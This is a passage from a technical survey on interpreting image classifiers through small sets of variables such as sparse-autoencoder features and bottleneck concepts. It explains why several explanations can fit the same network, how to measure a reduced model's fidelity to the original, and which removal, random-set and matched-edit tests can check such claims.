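A single, fixed network can have several good explanations. This is harder to dismiss than disagreement between SAEs with different seeds, which could mean only that some of the training runs went badly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studies tiny networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are only four possible inputs, and the networks get all of them right. The paper finds many circuits, parts of a network that work without the rest, that reproduce the network's outputs perfectly. A single circuit also had several valid interpretations. The experiments tested only two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of both in the same network.

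Every combination of inputs occurs here, so the smallest sufficient set of inputs is unique and contains both, but the internal variables are still not unique. Checking a model on every possible input can therefore show which inputs matter without showing which internal variables the model uses to decide.

Image classifiers are much larger than this network, which may make the problem worse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that when several explanations fit the data, the chance of finding a false one that happens to fit grows with the number of candidates. An SAE with 10,240 variables has nearly 10^18 possible sets of five. The paper acknowledges that its central idea, identifiability, is so far only an analogy, because nobody has formalised interpretability as a problem of statistical inference.

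More recent work finds that the choice of analysis matters too. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and reports that the evidence doesn't hold when those choices change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says it is hard to tell whether a computation found inside a model is sufficient for a behaviour or is one of several that produce it together.

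People who build a new classifier to replace the old one may also have to choose among similarly accurate models that rely on different concepts. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained groups of ten CBMs and kept those whose class and concept accuracy were both within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference model's. They listed each model's ten most important concepts and counted the distinct concepts across the lists. For ten models, the count could range from 10, if every list were the same, to 100, if no lists overlapped. It was 59 for a set of animal photographs, 61 for CIFAR-10 and 63 for birds.

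Training rewarded those models for differing, but CBMs that differed only in their random start also gave different counts of 43, 36 and 51. For the class "beaver", one of Feng and colleagues' models relied mostly on the absence of other animals' features, such as stripes, while another gave weight to chewing teeth and small size. These comparisons show that matching accuracy doesn't determine which concepts a replacement will use, but because they are between different models, they don't show that any one model has several bases for deciding.

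### Replies to the three findings

The usual answer to neural collapse is to take the variables from an earlier layer, where the representation has not yet been reduced to the class. This helps, but it leaves more of the computation in the head, which then needs its own explanation. There is also no fixed rule for choosing the layer. Yeh, Kim and colleagues recommend starting at the layer nearest the output and moving back until the user is satisfied. Using an earlier layer doesn't remove redundancy, since Nanda and colleagues report similar trends in intermediate layers. *Readout Representation* (2025) suggests that deeper layers may give up some redundancy for compactness, so moving back could increase redundancy.

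One response to overinterpretation is to require that a set be meaningful as well as sufficient. The concept-discovery method in the 2019 paper does this through its training objective, which rewards concepts whose closest image patches resemble the concept and penalises concepts that are too similar to one another. Such a requirement would rule out 51 scattered pixels and the random concepts that can make a CBM accurate. It would not rule out a collapsed variable that just means "cat" unless class names were also forbidden, as they are in De Santis and colleagues' labelling procedure. Redundancy would also remain, because several meaningful sets can be sufficient at once.

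Requiring a description to be meaningful to people can mislead. If a network relies on patterns that people can't recognise, a faithful description has to include them, and Carter and colleagues warn that methods which favour familiar-looking explanations will mislead users. Yeh, Kim and colleagues similarly concede that if a complete set of concepts makes no sense to people, the network may be basing its decisions on things that are hard to explain. Meaningfulness is a good reason to prefer a description for human use, but it isn't evidence that the network uses what is described.

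If the five groups of neurons carry the same information, a defender can respond to this redundancy by claiming only that the network uses that information, wherever it is stored, rather than any particular variables. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem might support a stronger claim, because under its assumptions there is only one efficient list of variables for describing a representation. In their text models, between 26% and 59% of variables matched between SAEs trained on different kinds of data. But a unique list of thousands of variables doesn't determine which few of them the model uses to make a decision. If two variables on the list always occurred together in the images being tested, either could serve in the retained set.

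The most modest reply is to claim only that the small set is a useful summary of what the model does. This answers all three objections because it makes no claim about how the model decides. Two summaries that make the same predictions are then equally good, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the temperature of a gas equally well.

A summary needs the kind of testing behind the gas law, which is reliable because people have varied temperature and volume separately and checked the pressure each time. In the leaf dataset, wrinkling and yellowing occur together, so a summary based on one agrees with a summary based on the other until someone photographs a smooth yellow leaf. Even an accurate summary can't support a claim about the variables it leaves out, such as "the model doesn't use the background", and that is often the claim an auditor most needs to check.

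## Measuring how well the reduced set reproduces the model's outputs

Even the modest claim that a few variables summarise a classifier needs a measure of how closely the outputs of a model using only those variables match the classifier's. Comparing the two models' accuracy isn't enough. Suppose each labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. They agree on all 1,000 if they give the same wrong answers on the same images, but on only 800 if they make their mistakes on different images.

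Two models with accuracies a and b agree on at least a + b − 1 of the images, because both must be right on at least that many. They agree on at most 1 − |a − b|, because exactly one of them is right on at least |a − b| of the images. Accuracy alone can't narrow this range further.

### Agreement between predicted classes

The most direct measure is agreement, the share of images for which the full and reduced models give the highest score to the same class. It needs no labels, but it is hard to interpret without a comparison, because two accurate models will often agree even if neither was trained to imitate the other. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) give the example of three independently trained networks that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The 55% network can agree with the 95% network on at most 60% of images, while the 75% network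 must agree with it on at least 70%.

Their paper is about distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". To find out how much of the agreement comes from imitation, they train a second student in the same way from an independent teacher and compare both students with the first teacher. If both agree with it equally often, the agreement comes from their skill at the task. The same control would work for a retained set. One would fit a reduced model to the network under study and another to a network of the same type trained from a different random start, then compare both with the first network. Images that the first network gets wrong are especially useful, because a model that was merely accurate would tend to label them correctly.

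Training a student network to match a teacher's outputs is difficult even when the two share an architecture and the student could in principle copy the teacher exactly. On handwritten digits, a small student reached over 99% agreement once it had enough training images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, a larger student fell far short of that. Adding artificial images to its training data raised agreement but lowered accuracy, because the student had been right in some cases where the teacher was wrong. Stanton and colleagues conclude that a key cause of the mismatch is that the optimisation is difficult. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that agreement still never reaches 100%. A reduced model can therefore disagree with the original because it was trained poorly, even if the retained variables contain all the information needed to match it.

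### Distance between probabilities

Agreement takes no account of confidence. Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j). If the original gives probabilities p and the reduced model gives q, one can measure the distance with the KL divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k),

averaged over the images.

In this example, the original classifier gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.40 for "cat", 0.50 for "dog" and 0.10 for "horse", so it wrongly answers "dog". The table shows three possible reduced models. The last column is the change in cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −ln of the probability given to the correct class.

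| Reduced model's cat, dog, horse | Answer | Same answer as original? | KL divergence | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | horse | no | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | dog | yes | 0.61 | +2.08 |
| 0.46, 0.45, 0.09 | cat | no | 0.01 | −0.14 |

A different model scores best on each measure. The model that predicts "horse" has exactly the original's loss, the one that predicts "dog" is the only one that makes the same prediction as the original, and the one that predicts "cat" has by far the closest probabilities to the original's. The "cat" model would also score best on accuracy because it alone is correct, but this is unrelated to its fidelity.

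Whether differences in labels or in probabilities matter depends on how the model is used. If a clinic refers every patient whose probability of disease is above 20%, a reduced model that gives 5% where the original gives 30% will change who gets referred, even though both models classify those patients as healthy. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) points out that a student model can do well on measures of its decisions while its probabilities differ substantially from the teacher's. It recommends also checking calibration, which is whether events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time.

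The KL divergence is sensitive to tiny probabilities and becomes infinite if the reduced model gives zero probability to a class that has a nonzero probability under the original. *ExplainReduce* (2025) instead uses the squared Hellinger distance, ½ Σ_k (√p_k − √q_k)², which is more numerically stable and never exceeds 1. The paper calls this distance "fidelity", so lower fidelity means a closer match, whereas higher agreement is better.

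One can also compare the class scores before softmax. This test is stricter, sometimes unnecessarily so. For example, adding 3 to all 1,000 ImageNet scores leaves every probability unchanged, but the Euclidean distance between the old and new scores is 3 × √1,000, or about 95.

### Recovered loss and its baseline

Researchers who evaluate SAEs often report how much of the network's loss the reconstruction recovers. They replace the representation z with its reconstruction ẑ, run the rest of the network and compute

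recovered loss = 1 − [L(ẑ) − L(z)] / [L(0) − L(z)].

L is the average cross-entropy loss, and L(0) is the loss when the representation is all zeros. As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

The zero baseline can make a poor reconstruction look good. Suppose the original loss is 1.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 1.6 and the loss with zeros is 7.0, close to the 6.9 from uniform guessing among 1,000 classes. The recovered loss is then 1 − 0.6/6, or 90%, even though the geometric mean probability of the correct class has dropped from 37% to 20%. If the zeros disrupted later layers enough to raise the loss to 13, the same reconstruction would score 95%.

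*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) raises this objection for language models, where setting a layer's activations to zero causes a very high loss. Its largest SAE scored 98.2%, but the paper's preferred measure was the computing power needed to train a language model with the same loss as the patched one.

An alternative baseline replaces the representation with its average instead of zeros. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that scores based on the two baselines are not comparable. Just before a final linear layer, the choice may make little difference. Each replacement gives all images the same class probabilities, so if the classes are equally common, neither loss can be lower than that of uniform guessing. When the replacement is made in an earlier layer, the layers after it can amplify the difference between using zeros and using the average.

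De Santis and colleagues measured recovered loss and recovered accuracy for the SAEs behind their concept bottleneck models. The SAEs recovered 89.5% of the loss and 98.4% of the accuracy for birds; 99.6% and 96.1% for skin lesions; and 97.7% and 96.7% for ImageNet. Neither measure can replace the other, because which one is higher depends on the dataset. The bird and ImageNet figures may be somewhat inflated, because the images came from the training sets of publicly available networks that had probably already learned from them.

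The average loss can also hide differences that cancel. If the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.5 on half the images and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, the recovered loss is 100%. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, avoid this by taking the absolute difference on each input before averaging. They then bound a language model's expected loss by adding three quantities:

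- the loss of a version that uses only a fixed list of SAE variables;
- the average absolute difference in loss between the original and the full reconstruction;
- a penalty for inputs that need variables missing from the list.

A bound computed from the model's own test loss would be tighter, but we would learn nothing about the SAE from it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained useful bounds for three language models, where "useful" means only better than uniform guessing. Their measure would also fail to detect the model in the table that answers "horse", because the probability of the correct class is unchanged.

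*SAEBench* (2025) treats a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes models trained on board games, where one type of SAE recovered more of the loss while another represented the board state at least as well.

### The completeness score

Recovered loss depends on one particular decoder. The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues asks how much of the model's accuracy one can recover from a set of concepts with the best available decoder:

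completeness = (A_S − A_0) / (A_f − A_0).

A_f is the accuracy of the original model, A_S is the best accuracy obtainable from the concept scores, and A_0 is the accuracy of guessing. If guessing gives 10%, the model 90% and the concepts 82%, the score is (0.82 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.90.

Yeh and colleagues obtain A_S as follows:

1. Project the representation of each part of the image onto each concept's direction, and set values below a threshold to zero.
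2. Scale the values for each part to length 1.
3. Train a small network, with 500 hidden units, to turn these concept scores back into a full representation.
4. Pass that representation through the original prediction head and measure accuracy against the true labels.

Because the score uses true labels, it doesn't measure how closely the concepts reproduce the model's outputs. In the worked example, the two models could agree on anywhere from 72% to 92% of images. The score can also exceed 1 if the reduced set avoids mistakes that the full model makes. In the earlier Waterbirds example, b alone got every label right and the b + 2s head got 95%. If guessing is right half the time, the completeness of b is (1 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5), or 1.11.

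Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, replace the true labels with the model's own predictions, because someone studying how an applicant's profession affects a loan decision doesn't need to know whether the applicant later repaid the loan. This version of the score is the right one for a claim about the model. The model's accuracy is 100% by definition, so if the concepts reproduce 85% of its predictions and guessing reproduces 10%, the score is (0.85 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.83.

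For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, Feng and colleagues show that the recovered accuracy can be calculated without any training. Suppose half the images contain stripes, and the model answers "zebra" for 90% of the striped images and 20% of the others. The best way to predict the model's answer from stripes alone is to guess "zebra" when they are present and "not zebra" when they are absent. This guess matches the model's answer on ½ × 90% + ½ × 80% = 85% of images.

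When classes differ in size, the value for guessing, A_0, should be the frequency of the most common answer. Suppose there are ten classes and 70% of the images belong to one of them. A decoder that receives no concepts can be right on 70% of the images by always answering with that class. If A_0 were 10% and the model's accuracy 90%, an empty set would have a completeness of 0.75. Setting A_0 to 70% reduces this to 0.

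Completeness can also make a description seem smaller than it is, because each concept is scored separately for every part of the image. Yeh and colleagues found 53 concepts for a classifier of 50 animal species. With a 7 × 7 grid of image parts, 53 concepts produce 2,597 scores, more than the 2,048 numbers in the final representation of a ResNet-50.

### Dividing the score with ConceptSHAP

Completeness belongs to the whole set. ConceptSHAP, also from Yeh and colleagues, divides it among the concepts using the Shapley value. For m concepts, the share of concept i is

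s_i = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)],

where η is the completeness score and the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. Put another way, one adds the concepts in every possible order, records how much the score rises when concept i arrives, and averages. If "stripes" has a completeness of 0.5 alone, "hooves" has 0.3 alone and the pair has 0.9, then stripes adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. Its share is 0.55, and hooves gets the remaining 0.35.

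The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a score among concepts that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Two concepts that contribute equally to every set must get equal shares, and a concept that never changes the score must get zero. If a scoring rule is a weighted sum of two others, its shares must be the same weighted sum of theirs. Two identical concepts with a joint score of 0.9 get 0.45 each, whereas a screen for conditional relevance would give both zero.

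A large share still doesn't mean that the model uses the concept. The earlier model outputs z_1 × z_2, and an unused variable, z_3, matches that output 90% of the time. Scored against the model's own output, z_3 alone has a completeness of 0.8, z_1 and z_2 each have zero alone, and z_1 and z_2 together have 1. Averaging over the six possible orders gives z_3 a share of 0.53 and the other two 0.23 each. z_3 gets the largest share because adding it raises completeness by 0.8 unless z_1 and z_2 are both already included.

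Yeh and colleagues compared ConceptSHAP with the effect of changing the input, using a classifier that predicted whether a film review was positive. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. They appended phrases typical of one concept to every test review and recorded the average prediction, which was 0.516 beforehand. Phrases of direct criticism lowered it to 0.103, while milder negative remarks lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the larger ConceptSHAP value, 0.306 compared with 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews that the stronger one misses, which would add to completeness without changing the predictions much.

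Computing ConceptSHAP exactly would require a completeness score for every subset of concepts. With 53 concepts there are about 9 × 10^15 subsets, so users have to estimate each concept's share from a sample of subsets. A per-class version measures accuracy only on images from one class. In this version, a grass-like concept was important to the animal classifier for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. This makes the background worth investigating, but the shares are based on the same label-based score, so they don't establish that the original classifier depended on it.

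### From reconstruction error to fidelity

Kůr and colleagues define completeness in terms of the model's outputs and connect it to the quality of the reconstruction. They define three errors, where v stands for the concept variables and ẑ for the representation that a decoder reconstructs from them:

- **Reconstruction error (RE)** is √(average of ‖z − ẑ‖²).
- **Fidelity error (FE)** is √(average of ‖g(z) − g(ẑ)‖²), where g is the original prediction head.
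- **Model completeness error (MCE)** is the lowest value that √(average of ‖f(x) − q(v)‖²) can approach when q may be any prediction head that receives v.

These errors satisfy

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE.

The inequality on the left holds because decoding v and then applying g is itself one way to predict the output from v. The best possible head can't do worse than this one. For the inequality on the right, assume that changing the representation by some distance changes the head's output by at most L times that distance. Then, for every image,

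‖g(z) − g(ẑ)‖ ≤ L × ‖z − ẑ‖.

Squaring both sides, averaging over the images and taking the square root gives FE ≤ L × RE.

The concepts therefore reproduce the model's outputs whenever the reconstruction is perfect, but they can also do so when it is poor. Suppose the head computes 3z_1 + 4z_2, for which L is √(3² + 4²) = 5. An error of (0.3, 0.4) in the representation has length 0.5 and changes the output by 2.5, the largest change possible for an error of that length. An error of (0.4, −0.3) has the same length but doesn't change the output.

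Kůr and colleagues checked how close the errors come to these limits on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They fitted PCA, NMF, k-means clustering, an SAE and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, each with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. In each of three runs, they fitted the methods on half of 25,000 images and measured the errors on the other half.

Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was 25% to 27% of the bound. One stage earlier, where the representation is still a 7 × 7 grid, it was 9% to 11%. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions to which the head is not very sensitive, which alone reduced the effect to about 26% of the maximum. At the earlier stage, errors at different locations also partly cancelled when the network averaged over the grid, leaving about 38% of that, or about 10% of the maximum.

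These percentages measure the looseness of the bound rather than the quality of the concepts. The fidelity error for the predicted class was about 6 points in that class's score. If the other scores stay fixed, a 6-point change in one class's score changes its odds against any other class by a factor of about 400. So the small sets in this experiment were far from reproducing the original outputs, which is unsurprising given that they had at most 50 concepts for 1,000 classes.

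To estimate the completeness error, Kůr and colleagues trained new heads on the concept variables. The better of the two heads they tried for each set reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%. A new head didn't help for k-means just before the final layer, because the original head already gave each cluster its average output. A different head might do better, so these results give only an upper bound on the completeness error. They also don't show whether a new head would help more with larger sets.

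MCE is informative only when measured on images the head was not trained on, as in this experiment. If every image in a finite dataset has a different value of v, a head can memorise the correct output for each value, and the completeness error on that dataset is exactly zero. This could happen even if v were a single variable that numbered the images.

### When concept contributions add up

An explanation often lists how much each concept contributed to a class score, and readers naturally expect the contributions to add up to that score. Kůr and colleagues consider three ways of calculating them:

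- Insertion starts with every concept at zero, adds one concept and records the change.
- Occlusion starts with all the concepts, sets one to zero and records the drop.
- Gradient-times-input multiplies the concept's value by the sensitivity of the score to it.

If the decoder and head are both linear apart from constants, the score is b + a_1v_1 + … + a_mv_m. All three methods then give concept i a contribution of a_iv_i, and these add up exactly. But the total is the score computed from the reconstruction, which differs from the original score by the fidelity error, so even a perfectly additive explanation may not match the original score.

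With a nonlinear head, the methods can disagree. Suppose the score is v_1 × v_2 and both concepts equal 1. Adding either concept to a baseline of zeros leaves the score at 0, so insertion gives each a contribution of 0. Removing either lowers the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a contribution of 1, as does gradient-times-input. The contributions add up to 0 for insertion and 2 for the other two methods, but the score is 1. Softmax, which converts scores to probabilities, is also nonlinear, so contributions that add up to the score generally won't add up to the probability.

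In the ResNet-50 tests, contributions from the four methods with linear decoders added up to within 0.00002 of the reconstructed score. With the nonlinear decoder and 50 concepts, insertion missed the reconstructed score by up to 3.5 points and occlusion by up to 4.5. Gradient-times-input was never off by more than 0.25. Kůr and colleagues prove an upper bound on this error based on how sharply the head and decoder curve, but the bound was hundreds of times larger than the errors they measured. Occlusion's totals were sometimes closer to the original score than the reconstructed score was, because its additivity error happened to cancel part of the fidelity error.

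### The original head or a refitted one

A refitted head can show that the retained variables contain the information needed to predict the model's output, but not that the model uses those variables. In the leaf dataset where yellowing and wrinkling always occur together, suppose the original head uses only the yellowing direction, and we keep only the wrinkling variable. With the yellowing direction held constant, the original head gives every leaf the same score, but a refitted head can reproduce all of the model's predictions from wrinkling.

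The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues keeps the original head, partly to take the model's own parameters into account. But computing the score also requires training a network to turn concept scores into a representation. In the leaf example, that network can learn to use the wrinkling score to set the value along the yellowing direction. The original head then gives the right answer, so wrinkling has a completeness of 1. If the head is linear and no class's weights are a weighted sum of the others', a flexible enough network can produce any class scores through it, so keeping the head imposes no restriction.

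How strict the test is therefore depends on whether any step between the retained variables and the output was trained specifically to recover that output. A decoder trained only to reconstruct the representation gives a stricter test than one trained on the output. Even then, success shows only that the original head works on the reconstruction, because the encoder may have inferred a missing property from another that accompanies it.

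Failure with the original head is also ambiguous, because it can happen even when no information is lost. For example, if a decoder returns every variable at half its proper size, the original head may give poor answers, but a refitted head can correct this by doubling its weights. Measuring with both heads helps separate the cases. If only the refitted head succeeds, the information is present in a form that the original head can't use properly.

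Refitted heads also differ in what they learn to predict. A head trained on true labels may correct the original model's mistakes, which improves accuracy but reduces fidelity. In their main experiments, Stanton and colleagues trained students only on the teacher's outputs. The size of the head also matters because a dense head can recover a model's accuracy from meaningless variables if there are enough of them, as the random-concept results showed. Leakage can have a similar effect with fewer variables.

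### What to put in place of the discarded variables

A refitted head takes only the retained variables as input, but the original head takes all of them, so each discarded variable needs a replacement value, as in ablation.

The choice of value can decide whether a set passes. Return to the head that computes b + 2s, where b is the bird and s the background, and suppose that both kinds of bird and both backgrounds are equally common and that bird and background match in 95% of images. The original answer always follows the background. Someone keeps b and replaces s:

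| Replacement for s | What the answer follows | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | the bird | 95% |
| Average, which is also zero | the bird | 95% |
| Value from a random image | that image's background | 50% |
| Value from an image with the same kind of bird | that image's background | 90.5% |

Setting the background value to zero removes it from the sum, so the head's output depends on the bird variable, b, which the original background value always outweighed. The resulting 95% agreement is a fair estimate of how well b predicts the model's outputs on these images. When the background value comes from a random image instead, the background still determines the output but is no longer correlated with the bird, so agreement drops to chance. This result better reflects how little b influences the original head. Taking the value from an image with the same kind of bird restores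 the correlation and most of the agreement.

The last two rows differ in whether they preserve correlations between variables, as do the two versions of the Shapley value that Chen and colleagues compared. Preserving correlations makes the replaced images more realistic but allows a retained variable to get credit for a discarded one that it predicts. In the leaf dataset, wrinkling would get a perfect score this way, because equally wrinkled leaves are also equally yellow.

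The choice also affects the size of the error when every answer stays the same. Suppose a discarded variable has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the head multiplies it by 3. The root mean square error in the score is then

- 3 × √(4² + 1²) = 12.4 with zero,
- 3 × 1 = 3 with the average,
- 3 × √2 = 4.2 with the value from a random image.

The average gives the smallest squared error of any constant. Most of the error from using zero is a shift of 12, which adding one constant would remove. But the average may be a value that the variable never takes. If a variable is +1 or −1 equally often, its average is zero, and a nonlinear head may respond to zero in a way it never does on real images.

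Zero is often a realistic value for an SAE variable, because most of these variables are inactive on most images. Setting them all to zero does not set the representation to zero, because the decoder still adds its constant, b_dec. Two papers that both report "zero ablation" may therefore have used different baselines.

The choice of replacement values also changes the denominator of the recovered loss. Replacing the whole representation with values from a random image usually makes the network give a confident answer for the wrong picture. This can produce a higher loss than using an average representation, which makes the network give every image the same probabilities. A higher baseline loss raises the score of the same reduced model. If the original loss is 1.0 and the reduced model's loss is 1.6, the score is 90% with a baseline loss of 7 and 94% with a baseline loss of 11.

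## Testing the reduced set by removal, random comparison and new data

A reduced model can match the original closely on average and still fail on a small group of images. Random sets of the same number of variables may match the original equally well, or the original may depend on something that is only correlated with the retained variables. An average fidelity score on familiar images can't rule out any of these problems, so each needs its own test.

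People who say that a few variables can stand in for a model may mean that the variables (1) predict the true labels as well as the model does, (2) reproduce the model's outputs, (3) change the outputs as the full model would, or (4) are what the model computes with. The table groups the tests by which of these claims they address.

| Test | Claim it bears on | Access to the original model |
|---|---|---|
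| New data | 1 and 2 | Outputs |
| Random sets of the same size | 1 and 2 | Outputs |
| Matched change | 3 | Outputs, if one edits the image |
| Removal | 3, or 4 if done inside the network | Outputs for edited images, otherwise internals |
| Invariance | 3, or 4 if done inside the network | Outputs for edited images, otherwise internals |
| Names | Any claim that relies on the names | None |

The last column applies only to variables that come from a separate encoder, such as a VAE. With these variables, an outside auditor who can only submit images and read the scores can test the first three claims but not the fourth. The same auditor could not compute SAE variables, because that requires the classifier's activations.

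### New images, group by group

The test images must not have been used to train the encoder, choose the variables or fit the reduced model's head. The tester runs both models on these images and reports how often they agree for each class, rare subgroups, images the original model gets wrong and images from a different source. Agreement far below the average in any group counts against using the reduced set for that group.

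Suppose that 200 of 10,000 test images show a waterbird on land, and that the reduced model agrees with the original on all the other images but on none of these. Overall agreement is 98%, with total failure on a subgroup that makes up 2% of the images. In general, if overall agreement is A and a subgroup makes up a share p of the images, agreement in the subgroup can be as low as

1 − (1 − A)/p,

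or zero if this is negative. Overall agreement of 99% guarantees only 50% in a 2% subgroup, and guaranteeing 90% there takes 99.8% overall.

Measuring agreement on the subgroup directly requires enough images from it. A random sample of 1,000 images would contain about 20 from a 2% subgroup. If the true agreement on that subgroup were 90%, the estimate would have a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. With 200 images from the subgroup, it would fall to 2.1 points.

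The images that the original model misclassifies are also a subgroup. A reduced model that always predicts the true label disagrees with the original on all of them, so it can't be used to explain why the original fails.

Accuracy losses are often concentrated in a few classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing any one unit from an older image network hardly changed overall accuracy but clearly lowered accuracy on particular classes. Removing the five most informative units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%.

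Training a network to work with few variables doesn't prevent unequal accuracy across classes. Nanda and colleagues measured this inequality using the Gini index, which is zero when every class has the same accuracy. At some levels of overall accuracy, a network trained so that the first few numbers of its representation would be useful on their own had more unequal results than ordinary networks.

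The choice of source matters when testing on images from a different source. *Position* (2026), which argues that explanations of networks should make testable predictions, recommends changes to the data that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the competing shortcuts. In Waterbirds, that means shuffling the backgrounds. A reduced model that uses only the bird would then often disagree with an original model that relies on the background.

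*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found such failures in models of language and computer code. Simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar data but matched them less closely on unfamiliar data, where they often performed worse. When Olson and colleagues replaced DINOv2's representation with SAE variables, accuracy fell on paintings and cartoons but not on photographs, which suggests a similar risk for images.

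One warning sign requires no labels. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal list every SAE variable that is among the k most active on at least one calibration input, then count the new inputs that have a variable outside the list among their k most active. They did this for language models, but it would work equally well for images. For example, if all the calibration photographs were taken in summer, a variable for snow might be missing from the list, and the count would rise when winter photographs arrived.

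### Random sets of the same size

To test whether the retained set scores better than a random choice would, the tester draws, say, 200 random sets of the same size from the same candidates. The tester fits a head to each random set in the same way and scores it on the same images. If r of the random sets score at least as well as the retained set, (r + 1)/201 estimates the probability that a random choice would do so.

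A retained set that scores about as well as randomly chosen sets may still reproduce the model's outputs well enough to replace it. But its score is not evidence that the model relies on those variables rather than others. Such a result is plausible because a random fifth of a ResNet-50's last layer can do nearly as well as the whole layer.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) made this comparison for SAE variables. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings: a middle layer of DINOv2, a late layer of SigLIP (an encoder trained on images paired with text), and a late layer of DINOv2 with half as many SAE variables. Li sampled 128 variables per SAE and kept those whose removal had nearly the same effect as removing their counterparts in each of the other four SAEs. Li scored the set by how much of the layer's variation it could reconstruct.

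In the middle layer of DINOv2, the retained set beat all 200 random sets on every SAE. In SigLIP, it did so on four of the five SAEs. In the late layer of DINOv2, it beat all 200 on only one SAE, and on two others it beat only 50 and 28 of them. Variables that recur across seeds therefore do not always give better reconstruction than variables picked at random.

The result also depends on what the random sets contain. Nanda and colleagues found that a random selection of neurons did much better than the same number of random mixtures of the whole layer. A retained set of neurons might easily outperform random mixtures but do no better than randomly chosen neurons, so the random sets should come from the same candidates as the retained set.

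A separate test compares learned variables with ones that have random directions, to see whether learning helped. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE whose decoder directions stayed random explained 43% of the variation in a language model's activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. The gap was much smaller for classifiers that could use only a single SAE variable, which scored 0.669 with random directions and 0.721 with trained ones. For CLIP, the comparison was only visual. In two of the four layers, some trained variables responded to clearer themes than random ones did, but many trained variables in the other two layers were ambiguous.

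### Making the same edit in both models

Two models can give the same output for every image in a dataset and still respond differently when something changes. To test for this, the tester edits an image, runs both models before and after, and compares the changes in their scores. If δ_f is the change in the full model's scores and δ_r the change in the reduced model's, the error is

ε = Σ ‖δ_r − δ_f‖² / Σ ‖δ_f‖²,

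with both sums taken over the test images. If the reduced model always changes in the right direction but by half the right amount, ε is 0.25. If it doesn't change at all, ε is 1, and if it changes by the right amount in the opposite direction, ε is 4. A high ε counts against the claim that the reduced model responds as the original does.

Suppose that, in the dataset where every leaf is either both yellow and wrinkled or neither, yellowing and wrinkling each have a value of 0 or 1. The original model's score for disease is 3 times the yellowing, and the reduced model's is 3 times the wrinkling. The two scores match on every leaf, but turning a diseased leaf green lowers the original model's score by 3 and leaves the reduced model's unchanged, so ε = 1.

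Smoothing out the wrinkles leaves the original model's score unchanged, so the denominator is zero and ε is undefined. Edits that shouldn't affect the original are an important part of the test, so the tester should report the reduced model's response to them in score units.

Li used this measure to compare two SAEs of the same network by removing a variable found by one SAE, separately removing its closest match in the other, and comparing the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. Of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, 12% passed in the middle layer of DINOv2, 41% in SigLIP and 70% in the late layer of DINOv2. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches, and none passed when the second SAE had random directions.

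The test found differences that a comparison of directions had missed. In the middle layer of DINOv2, 512 pairs had a similarity above 0.7 for both their encoder and their decoder directions, which is close to Paulo and Belrose's standard for counting a variable as shared. Yet 208 of these pairs failed the test. Two variables can point in the same direction but be active on different parts of an image, so that removing one has a different effect from removing the other.

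Li also tried a faster test that compares what the two variables add at the edited layer, without running the rest of the network. In the middle layer of DINOv2, it took 0.010 seconds per pair instead of 1.081, and its result differed from the full test's on only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. But on new images, one pair repeatedly passed the faster test and failed the full one, with errors of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output. The faster test is therefore suitable for screening, but claims about the output should rest on the full test.

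DINOv2 and SigLIP are encoders without a class head, so these results concern representations, not class scores. When Li measured only the single vector per image that a classifier would receive, the pass rates were similar, from 13% to 69%. Li also made both edits in the same network. The study therefore shows how to measure a matched change, but not how often reduced classifiers pass.

### Holding the retained variables constant

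A removal test checks whether the original model needs the retained variables. The tester sets all of them to fixed values, such as their averages, and runs the model with everything else unchanged. If the model still gives the same answers, that counts against the claim that the retained set is necessary.

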